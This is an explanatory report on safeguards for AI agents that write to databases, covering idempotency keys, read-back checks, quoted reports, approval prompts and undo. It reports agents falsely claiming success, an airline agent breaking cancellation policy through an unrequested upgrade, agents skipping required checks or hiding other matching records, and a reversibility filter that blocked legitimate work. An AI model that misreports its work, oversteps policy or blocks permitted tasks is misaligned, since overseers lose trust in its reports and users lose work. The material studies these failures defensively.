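| Unknown | The read failed or may be out of date | Wait, read again, and ask a person if the answer stays unclear |

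If the agent archived record 4127, the postcondition is false, but repeating the write would not fix the problem. The tool should stop and ask staff to restore the record.

The version check makes archiving 4172 safe to repeat. Suppose the first request is merely slow, so the tool finds the record unchanged and sends the command again. The second command moves the record to version 3. When the slow request reaches the database, it changes nothing because it applies only to version 2.

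An email, a refund or a new order has no earlier version to check. For these, the tool needs an idempotency key, an identifier that it creates before the first attempt and sends with every repeat. A mail service, for example, stores the key with the result. If the service receives a request with a key it has already stored, it returns the stored result and doesn't send a second email. This works only if the service supports keys and the tool reuses the same one.

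Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the action:

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

The time period lets the agent deliberately repeat an action later. But if the periods are five minutes long, a request at 10:44:58 and a retry at 10:45:03 get different keys, and Ana gets two emails. The same happens if the model rewords the email before retrying. The shop could avoid both problems by having the gateway create one key for each action within a request and attach it to every attempt. For example, the gateway could create the key from the request number r-5531 and the words "closure email".

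### What a checking wrapper achieved

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined these ideas in a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code around each tool. The wrapper sends the write with a key and passes on any response that reports success or a definite failure. If the outcome is ambiguous, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits and runs the check. It treats "true" as success, waits and checks again on "unknown", and resends the write with the same key on "false".

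They compared the wrapper with plain retrying on their simulated customer and invoice tasks. Every agent used the same small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task | Fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
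| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level of the customer task, the wrapper raised the number of successful runs from 16 of 25 to all 25, and cut the number of runs with duplicates from 18 to 5. Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant. The five remaining runs with duplicates are surprising, because a key that every tool honoured should have prevented repeated actions.

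A separate experiment on the customer task compared the parts of the wrapper. An agent that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and caused duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper, which checked and then retried if necessary, succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. The difference between the two checking agents may be due to chance, but retrying after the check had no visible benefit. In these simulations, timeouts occurred after the tool had received the request, so the work was often already done.

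The published algorithm runs its check only after an ambiguous response, so it misses a write that did half its work and returned "success". It would also miss the failure in the shop's tool, which returns "OK" after changing no rows. A tool for customer records should therefore check the postcondition after every write, whatever the response.

The algorithm also cannot return "unknown", so when its rounds run out it returns "failure", even if the write may have gone through. The experiment allowed one retry, and with that limit the published steps send the second attempt and return "failure" without checking the response. An owner who is told that an email failed may well send it again by hand.

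### Why a read-back cannot settle every timeout

Comparison with an agent told to retry blindly makes any check look good. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine more recent models, in most runs with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. The test had six simulated services, including billing, email, support tickets and a database. Li injected faults and compared each of 25,930 runs with a log of what the services had really done. The six strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced these rates of duplicates:

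| Fault | What really happened | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Lost response | The write went through, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | The write went through, but the agent got a server error | 8% |
| Late write | The request was still waiting when the agent got a timeout | 56% |
| Double delivery | The network delivered the request twice and the agent got a success message | 74% |

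Strong models rarely duplicated a write after a lost response, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of runs with a lost response. Li also rebuilt the wrapper of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, which checks before retrying, and found that it hardly changed the results. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 77% of faulty runs without a duplicate whether or not it had the wrapper, and a weaker Microsoft model improved from 59% to 62% with it.

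Late writes are harder, and Li proves that checking cannot solve them in general. Suppose the tool's email to Ana times out. Either the request is lost, or it is in a queue and will go out in ten minutes. Until then, the sent mail folder looks the same in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job within five minutes when the request is lost has to resend the email within that time. It will also resend when the request is only delayed, because it sees the same evidence, and Ana will then get the email twice.

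More generally, suppose the agent always completes the task within time T after a request is lost, and a new value takes time λ to become visible. If the original request is instead delayed by more than T + λ, the agent always produces a duplicate. The proof assumes that the action has no key and that the agent knows no limit on the delay.

If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long, plus λ, and then read. In Li's simulation, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Among agents that chose their own waiting time, all 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write caused a duplicate, mostly because they allowed for the lag in reading but not for the delay in the write itself.

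Keys worked much better than waiting. When every write in the simulation accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 late writes with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or invented a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. A gateway that creates and attaches the key prevents both mistakes.

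Stale reads led to duplicates even when the write was not late. After a lost response, agents that checked before repeating the write caused duplicates in 13.4% of runs if the read could lag, compared with 0.8% if it was always current. Duplicates were less common on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on services that did (28% or more). When they could not check, the strong models usually asked the simulated human operator, who always knew the answer, whereas real staff would often have to investigate first.

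Telling an agent that a tool will check the result can also make the agent less careful. One of Li's wrappers included a notice to the model that the wrapper would verify the result before any repeat. When writes took effect late, GPT-6 Sol with this notice asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the wrapper could not detect a delayed request either.

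The shop should therefore record an action with an unknown result as unresolved. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two agents that are allowed two payments between them. One agent's payment times out, so the software assumes it failed and returns the money to the budget. The other agent, which has already made one payment, spends the returned money on another. Then the delayed payment goes through, making three payments in total. Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until the payment service confirms what happened, because a timeout does not prove that the payment failed.

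### Requiring a check before the agent reports success

An agent can have access to a read-back and still report success without using it. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tests a rule meant to prevent this in mechanical design. Four models wrote code for parts such as flanges and brackets from 13 written specifications, and software measured the finished shapes exactly. The researchers counted a silent failure when an agent said it was done but its part, though a valid shape, broke the specification.

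| Condition | Silent failures in 156 attempts | Share of "done" claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 | 64% |
| Measurements, but the agent could claim success without waiting for them | 14 | 68% |
| Measurements required before the claim | 5 | 96% |

Under the strict rule, if the agent changed the code and said "done" in the same message, the software did not accept the claim. It measured the new part, showed the agent the numbers and let it decide again. The agents received the same kind of measurements under the looser rule, so the drop from 14 failures to 5 suggests that the order of events matters. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and two of the four models ran under the looser rule three months later than under the strict one. The rise in correct claims from 68% to 96% is much harder to explain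 by chance.

Part of the improvement came from agents claiming success less often. They did so in 81% of attempts under the strict rule, compared with 98% when they had no measurements. It is more useful for a shop owner to hear that the agent could not confirm a change than to be told falsely that it was made.

The rule carries over to customer records fairly directly, because a database can return stored values as exactly as the design software measures a part. The gateway could hold back any message reporting success until the agent has read the record back after its last write. But a customer record can change a second after the check, whereas nobody else alters a part while an agent is designing it. The experiment also does not show how well the rule works when reads return out-of-date values, because measurements of a new part are always current.

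An agent can read back accurate values and still report a failed change as done. One agent in the experiment made a bushing, a hollow cylinder, whose hole stopped after 15 of its 30 millimetres. The measurements showed this, and the agent mentioned that the hole was half the required length, but it still ended with "done". The agents had to compare the numbers with the specification themselves. A tool for customer records can do the comparison in code and return "passed" or "failed".

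The benefit is also smaller for models that already report their results carefully. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the postcondition reduced incorrect final claims across 144 matched pairs of runs, with a pooled improvement of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). The GPT model in the test gained nothing because it was already cautious about claiming success.

Agents often skip the check when nothing enforces it. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 tasks with files and documents, and wrote rules requiring them to look at the existing data before a write and read the file again afterwards. Without enforcement, Gemini 3 Flash made 281 writes and 685 reads and broke at least one rule in 21 of the tasks, most often by writing without a check. In one task it made only two calls, one to fetch experiment results and one to write them to a file.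 The totals do not show how many of the 281 writes went unchecked, since many reads have nothing to do with a write.

The researchers' system, SOTERIA, makes the agent write a plan first and uses a theorem prover to test whether the plan follows the rules. During the run, it blocks any call that would break a rule. Under SOTERIA, the same model made 62 writes and 658 reads and broke no rules. A filter that looks at one call at a time can block a write that has no read before it, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards, so SOTERIA also checks for missing follow-up reads at the end of the task.

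Enforcing strict rules did not always help the agent finish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file tasks without enforcement and 18.6% with it. However, without enforcement it completed only 11.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule, so enforcement increased the number of acceptable results.

### When the test passes and the result is still wrong

A postcondition checks only what its author thought to include. The one for record 4172 doesn't check phone numbers. If the owner wanted Ana's new number moved to 4127 and the agent forgot, the test would still pass and the shop would keep calling the old number. Rodrigues and colleagues had the same problem with their own tests. When they added conditions, such as the depth of a hole, 18 of 519 earlier verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The original tests had missed 17 silent failures.

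The agent may also succeed in making a change that the user didn't intend. In the design experiment, the specification of one bracket could be read in two ways. The automatic test used one reading and the human expert used the other, and that task accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the main comparison. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to "remove" a record may mean archive, merge or erase, and a read-back cannot show which one they meant.

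The risk is greatest when the agent writes its own postcondition. If it mistakes customer 4127 for the duplicate, it will check that 4127 is archived and 4172 is still active, and the mistaken write will pass. The shop can prevent this by building conditions into the tool that don't depend on which record the agent believes is the duplicate, for example that an archived customer has no orders and that every order belongs to an active customer.

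In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for a correct result reached through an unacceptable procedure. They had a second model review runs that were marked as successful on τ-bench's simulated airline and retail desks. It judged whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described the policy and the data correctly, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model tested, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed on at least one of these points. Excluding these runs from the successes lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58% and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%.

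The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judging model on about 94% of them. But many of the violations were false statements to the customer that involved no improper write. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the most common fault was misstating the policy. The figures therefore overstate how often an agent reached the right data through forbidden changes.

He and colleagues describe a run in which an agent made a forbidden change. A customer asked to cancel two flight reservations, and the airline allowed cancellations only under certain conditions. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown part of either trip. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched the expected one.

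The shop's agent could succeed corruptly by archiving 4172 without looking at the order counts and picking the right record by luck. Every part of the postcondition would still pass. To catch this, the gateway has to examine the sequence of calls. He and colleagues write such rules as logical formulas, for example that every cancellation must follow a successful check of the same reservation. The shop's rule would require the agent to read both records and their orders before any archive command. The gateway has to look for that read in the log of tool calls, because the history table records only writes.

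### What the checks cost

A read-back adds at least one read for every write. If writes are as common as Cuadron and colleagues found, a 20-step customer-service task has about three, and checking each one adds three calls, or 15%. If the gateway runs the check in code, the extra work is a database query that usually takes a few milliseconds, and the only extra text the model has to read is "passed" or "failed".

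Checks by strong models add little processing because the models already make them. In Li's simulation, agents averaged 8.7 tool calls per run both with and without the wrapper that checks before retrying, and the wrapper increased the amount of text they processed by about 1%. Checks that lead to new attempts require more processing. In the design experiment, the average input per attempt rose from 211 to 2,821 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the output roughly doubled.

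SOTERIA's plans made airline tasks more expensive, since the agent needed a new plan after each message from the customer. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average cost per task rose from 2 to 13 cents. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from 21 to 4 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

Waiting is the check that takes the longest. In the simulation with delays of up to two hours, the rule to wait an hour raised the average run from about 3 minutes to 50. Runs in which a wrapper attached a key to every write took 1.5 minutes and were correct more often. The shop should therefore choose a mail or payment service that accepts keys, if it can, and use long waits only for services that don't.

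Someone also has to write the postconditions, because software cannot work out from a tool call what the owner wanted. He and colleagues spent a few hours writing 24 to 41 rules for each of their three sets of tasks, and later had to correct some rules and add missing ones. The effort grows with the number of different actions, not the number of records, so the shop can use the same test for every customer it archives.

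## What should people be told about a change, and when should they be asked first?

A read-back gives the shop's gateway the stored values, but the owner still has to hear about them. An agent can repeat the request before acting, so that the person can check that it understood, and quote the stored values afterwards, so that the person can check what happened. For Ana's two records, these messages would look like this:

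| Mistake | Repeat before acting | Quoted report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes 4127 for the duplicate | "I will archive 4127, which has 12 orders" | "Archived 4127, which has 12 orders" |
| The agent chooses 4172 but sends 4127 | "I will archive 4172, which has no orders" | "Archived 4127, which has 12 orders" |
| The write matches no rows | "I will archive 4172, which has no orders" | "Changed 0 records; 4172 is still active" |

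The owner could stop the first mistake before it happened. When the agent transposes the digits or the write matches nothing, the repeat looks correct, and only the quoted report reveals the problem. The message "duplicate removed" would hide all three.

The order count matters more than the record number, because 4127 and 4172 look alike and the owner may not know which is which. Twelve orders on a supposed duplicate are hard to overlook. The tool, not the model, should fill in both details, as with the audit stamp.

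### Read-back in aviation and medicine

A pilot who receives a clearance, such as permission to climb to a certain altitude, repeats it over the radio while the controller listens for mistakes. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre. Pilots made nine read-back errors in response to 1,169 instructions (0.77%), and controllers corrected seven of them.

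Controllers do not always catch read-back errors. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) cites recordings in which controllers corrected 89% of read-back errors from aircraft en route but only 50% from aircraft on the ground. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) mentions a study of the airspace around airports in which controllers missed 92%, though differences in method may explain much of the gap between the studies.

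Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 incident reports, mostly from pilots, to find out why errors go uncaught. In 47% of the communication errors, the pilot repeated the clearance wrongly and the controller did not correct it. In 25% the pilot gave no read-back, and in 18% the controller made the mistake and did not notice it when the pilot repeated it. These shares describe reported incidents, not everyday radio traffic, because people seldom report errors that were corrected at once.

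Cardosi and colleagues attribute many missed read-back errors to expectation. Over 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers expect a correct one and tend to hear it. In one incident, the controllers noticed that a pilot had repeated the wrong altitude for a turn but missed that the pilot had also said 13,000 feet instead of 10,000 in the same message.

A pilot can also repeat an altitude correctly and then enter a different one in the autopilot. *Downlink of pilot selected levels*, a paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes a check for this. The aircraft transmits the altitude the pilot selected, and the controller receives an alert if it differs from the cleared one. Pilots still have to confirm the clearance. The transmitted altitude is the closest equivalent to a quoted report, because it comes from the equipment and not the pilot's words.

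Hospital staff use read-back for telephoned orders and test results. Under a safety goal described in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the person receiving the message writes it down, reads it back and waits for the caller to confirm it. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested the practice at three health care organisations. Read-back revealed 29 errors in 822 calls from laboratories (3.5%), and the callers corrected them all. It added an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error corrected. The count excludes any errors the callers missed.

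### Where the comparison with agents fails

Read-back depends on a second person who listens to the repeat and knows what the message should have been. An agent that checks its own repeat has no such person, and neither does an agent that writes its own postcondition.

An agent's own words can even weaken a check by another model. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews risky commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' responses. When Anthropic included those too, the reviewer became worse at catching actions the user had not authorised.

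The owner can act as an independent listener, but may find it harder than a controller to spot a wrong number. A controller who clears an aircraft to 10,000 feet knows the right number, whereas the owner asked for "the duplicate" and may never have seen the number 4172, so the report needs details the owner will recognise. Sometimes another person can judge the change better. If the agent changes Ana's phone number, the shop should email the old and new numbers to Ana, who knows which is right.

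Repeating an instruction accurately also doesn't help if the person giving it made a mistake and doesn't notice it in the repeat. One controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050, and missed the error when the pilot correctly read back 200. An owner who types "archive 4127" by accident could miss the error in the same way, unless the agent mentions the twelve orders.

### What a quoted report should contain

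If the agent archives the right record, the owner could receive this report:

```text
Archived 1 customer (request r-5531)
Record:      4172, Ana Ruiz, 0 orders
Status:      active -> archived
Left alone:  4127, Ana Ruiz, 12 orders, active
Not done:    phone number 555-0142 not copied to 4127
To reverse:  ask staff to restore 4172
             by 31 December 2026, 10:42 UTC
```

The number of records shows whether the write was too broad. The "not done" line keeps the owner from assuming the agent merged the two records. The deadline comes from the purge date stored with the record.

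Agents often don't tell the user that another record also matched the request. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could fit more than one record. When the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead in one version of the test mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. The shop's tool should therefore fill in the "left alone" line itself.

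The report should also be short. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of radio traffic and found more read-back errors once a controller's message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. They recommend no more than three topics per message. This limit doesn't apply exactly here, because the owner doesn't have to remember the report and repeat it, but listing every unchanged field would make the important line harder to find.

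### Reporting 5,000 changes

Suppose the owner later asks the agent to archive every customer who has never ordered and has not logged in for three years, and 5,000 records match. Nobody will read 5,000 lines, so the report needs totals, exceptions and samples instead:

```text
Archived 4,962 of 5,000 matching customers (request r-5602)
Active customers:  21,340 -> 16,378
Skipped:           31, changed since the agent read them [list]
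Refused:           7, have since placed an order [list]
Borderline:        the 10 archived customers with the
                   most recent logins [list]
Random sample:     20 archived customers [list]
To reverse:        ask staff to restore request r-5602
                   by 4 January 2027
```

The owner can check that 4,962, 31 and 7 add up to 5,000. The number of active customers should also have fallen by 4,962, unless someone signed up in the meantime. A link to the full list lets staff look up any customer who complains.

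If a share p of the archived customers should have stayed active, the chance that a random sample of n customers includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 20 customers, that is 88% if one in ten is wrong, but only 18% if one in a hundred is. Reaching 95% in the one-in-a-hundred case would take a sample of about 300. A small sample is good for catching a misunderstood request, but it will probably miss scattered mistakes. The borderline list helps because it shows the customers for whom a small error in the date would matter most.

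### Asking first or allowing undo

Unlike a quoted report, a request for permission comes before the change, but it is less safe than it seems because people stop reading questions they almost always answer with "yes". Salon (2000) described the interface designer Jef Raskin's argument that after a few "are you sure?" messages, people click "OK" by habit, even when they should cancel.

Aza Raskin argues in *A List Apart*'s "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo" that a louder warning only makes people want to dismiss it faster. Some software requires people to type the name of the thing they are deleting, but then they concentrate on the typing instead of the decision. Raskin concludes that software should carry out the command at once and offer to undo it, as Gmail does with deleted messages.

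Data from AI agents support the point about habit. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

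Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison may make auto mode look better than it is, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

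Letting people write their own permission rules doesn't solve the problem if most of the rules still require the agent to ask. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 114 of the 140 rules participants wrote told the agent to ask when the situation arose. Agents in this group carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them.

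Prompts also tend to leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, the prompt "Archive customer 4127?" leaves out the twelve orders, which are in another table.

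A better prompt would include the order count and the restore date. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. *POLAR* (2026) also works out the recovery steps, so that the person can inspect them before approving the action.

An automatic reviewer like Anthropic's would not reliably catch the transposed digits, because it cannot see the search results. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer can't tell whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block that because the user had not identified the job. In the shop, the same rule could block the correct archiving of 4172 as well as the mistaken archiving of 4127.

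Undo only helps if someone notices the mistake. Aza Raskin describes deleting the wrong event from Google Calendar, which had no undo at the time, and not being sure which event he had deleted. A person who clicks the wrong button often realises it within seconds, but an owner who delegated the work doesn't get that chance, so undo is of little use to them without a report that quotes what changed.

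*Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act without approval. The shop also needs the old values, permission to restore them, a tested restore procedure and a way to protect later changes to the record.

### When there is no second chance

Undo cannot recall an email that Ana has read. An executive interviewed by IT Brew made a similar point about bank transfers and other actions that take effect outside the company. The agent should ask before taking such actions, even though people may approve requests out of habit. Anthropic now makes auto mode the default for most users but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

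*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that asks for approval before only some actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe", so a second model decides whether to ask. That decision can be difficult because one click may save a draft and another may send a refund.

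The shop could use these rules:

| Change | Before the write | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a customer with no orders, when only one record fits the request | No question | Quoted report with the restore date |
| Archive a customer when two records fit the request | Ask which one, showing the order counts | Quoted report naming both records |
| Archive 5,000 customers | Ask once, showing all the changes together | Totals, exceptions and samples |
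| Send an email or refund | Ask, showing the recipient and the exact text or amount | Confirmation from the mail or payment service |

Approval requests are more useful when they are rare. If agents made 10,000 writes a day and someone spent five seconds approving each one, the approvals would take almost 14 hours. Routine reports can wear people down too, so the shop could combine the reports into a daily summary and interrupt the owner only when a check fails.

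The shop can also test whether staff pay attention to the remaining questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The shop might occasionally have the agent propose archiving a test customer that has orders. If staff approve it, they are probably approving real mistakes too.

### Reviewing staged changes

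With staged changes, the agent writes its proposal to a separate table, and the customer table stays as it was until someone approves. For the transposed digits, the gateway would store this row:

```sql
INSERT INTO proposed_changes
  (request_ref, record_id, read_version,
   field, old_value, new_value)
VALUES
  ('r-5531', 4127, 7, 'status', 'active', 'archived');
```

The gateway then looks up both customers and shows the owner the difference between the current and proposed data:

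| Record | Orders | Status now | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4127, Ana Ruiz | 12 | active | **archived** |
| 4172, Ana Ruiz | 0 | active | no change |

The owner can see the mistake while the customer with twelve orders is still active. The table appears as early as a repeat would, and it has much of the accuracy of a quoted report because it shows the actual command and the current data instead of the agent's description of them.

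After approval, the gateway should apply the stored row rather than have the agent send the command again, because the agent could transpose the digits when resending it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. The gateway still needs to check the record's version before writing, since a colleague may have changed the record while the proposal was waiting, and to read the record back afterwards.

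Staging also replaces 5,000 approval requests with one. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests people look harder at a whole plan, although they may reject some plans only because they prefer a different approach. The review page for the 5,000 customers would need the same totals, borderline cases and random sample as the later report.

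The person reviewing the changes should be able to correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms are moving beyond a choice between approving and rejecting. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can let a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs. In the shop, the owner could replace 4127 with 4172 without starting again.

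The main drawback of asking first is delay. Until the owner approves, staff see both of Ana's records, and the shop might still send her two vouchers. CJ Combs, the consultant who worked with the cleaning company, set up a temporary holding area for its new records. A second agent collects them there and notifies an employee, who can undo a change that looks like a duplicate or has overwritten a good record. This helps only if the employee responds to the notices.

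### An interface that shows what cannot be reversed

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built TaskVM, an interface for supervising agents that click and type in ordinary apps. It shows what the user wants to change, what has to stay the same and what the apps currently display. After the transposed write, the shop's owner might see this:

| Item | Desired | Preserve | Observed |
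|---|---|---|---|
| Status of 4172 | archived | – | active |
| Status of 4127 | – | active | archived |
| Orders of 4127 | – | 12 | 12 |

TaskVM counts a task as complete only if the observed values match both the desired and the preserved values, so this task would fail on two lines. A separate verifier checks new screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning, but it runs on the same model as the agent and could misread the screen in the same way.

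The interface also labels each step as reversible, compensatable (a further action can offset it) or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it can restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse automatically. An owner undoing a clean-up would learn in advance that the archived records could be restored but a completed payment could not be reversed automatically.

TaskVM uses only information a person could see on the screen and removes hidden database numbers. If the shop's customer page showed names without record numbers or order counts, Ana's two records would look the same to the agent, the verifier and the owner.

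TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks. The same model met them all in 18 when it worked directly and in 17 when it planned first. Differences this small could be due to chance. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. When tasks required restoring earlier data, TaskVM succeeded in four of six cases. The other two agents had no restore command and failed in all eight of their cases.

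Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise an agent using both TaskVM and a chat interface. The agent's actions were prerecorded, so it behaved the same way in both. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat. Eleven people used rollback at least once with TaskVM, compared with two with chat.

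Participants did not correct the agent's errors more successfully with TaskVM. By the end of the task, 18 of the 35 scored corrections were right with each interface. Yang and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that neither interface made it easier to step in. But trust rose without any measured improvement in people's corrections, which could be a problem if that trust leads them to check less.

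## How are several changes undone together, and which cannot be undone?

Restoring one archived customer takes a single command. But an agent handling one request may change several records and send a message. The owner then has to undo the changes together without damaging other people's later work, and some of the effects may be impossible to undo.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Some actions, such as searches, have no effect on the world and leave nothing to undo. A reversible action has an exact inverse. If a is the action and a<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse, then

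exec(a<sup>−1</sup>) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec means carrying out an action, ∘ means that the action on its right happens first, and id is the operation that changes nothing. If action a archives customer 4172, a<sup>−1</sup> makes the customer active again. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action, called the compensation, can lead to an acceptable result. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would take too many resources.

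In a real database, the equation holds only for the business data. After the shop archives and then restores a customer, the customer's version number is two higher and the history table has two new rows.

Ten ordinary actions in the shop fall into the classes like this:

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for customers named Ana Ruiz | No effect | It only reads data |
| Count a customer's orders | No effect | It only reads data |
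| Archive a customer | Reversible | Staff can restore the record until the purge date |
| Change a phone number | Reversible | The audit stamp holds the old number |
| Move an order to another customer | Reversible | The audit stamp holds the old customer number |
| Charge a card | Compensable | A refund returns the money, but both payments stay on the statement |
| Book a courier | Compensable | The courier accepts cancellations for a fee |
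| Email a customer the wrong delivery date | Compensable | A second email can correct the date |
| Email a customer's details to a stranger | Irreversible | The stranger may already have read them |
| Purge a customer who is in no backup | Irreversible | No copy of the data remains |

How far an action can be undone depends as much on the shop's tools as on the action itself. Without audit stamps, changing a phone number would be irreversible unless someone remembered the old one. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, but a shop can compensate for one if its payment service offers refunds. They conclude that a better model cannot make an action easier to undo once it has happened. Better tools can make undoing easier, and so can leaving the irreversible steps until last.

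Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of an agent's tools that have no effect or are exactly reversible. For the ten actions above, ρ is 0.5. They infer that at least (1 − ρ)n of an agent's n steps will be hard to undo, or half of them here. This holds only if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but Cuadron and colleagues found that most of an agent's steps only read data.

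A sequence of actions is only as reversible as its weakest step. *POLAR* turns this into a number by giving each tool a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible) and taking the lowest score in the sequence:

φ(sequence) = min(φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub>)

In the tests, the software blocked any change that scored below 0.80. This improved results for four of the six models on simulated airline tasks but worsened them for five on retail tasks. With gpt-oss-120B, the average retail score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The task scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, but they suggest that refusing every change that can't be cleanly undone can block a lot of legitimate work.

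### What a tool's labels reveal

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets a tool's provider attach labels that describe the tool's behaviour to the client, the software that runs the agent. In the November 2025 version, three of the labels concern writes:

| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
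| `destructiveHint` | The tool may overwrite or remove things, not only add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same details has no further effect | False |

These labels do not match the classes of reversibility. Sending an email only adds something, so a provider can correctly label a mail tool as non-destructive even though nobody can recall a sent email. Archiving a customer overwrites a status, which makes it destructive, yet staff can reverse it in seconds. A client that asked for permission only before destructive calls would ask the owner before archiving the customer but send the email without asking.

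The protocol does not check the labels either, so a tool labelled read-only could still delete a table. Its specification calls the labels hints and tells clients not to trust them unless they trust the server that supplies them. The shop can reasonably use the labels on tools it wrote itself, for example to decide which calls the gateway may repeat after a timeout. It should still use the permissions on the agent's login to limit what the agent can do.

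### One mistake and a later correction

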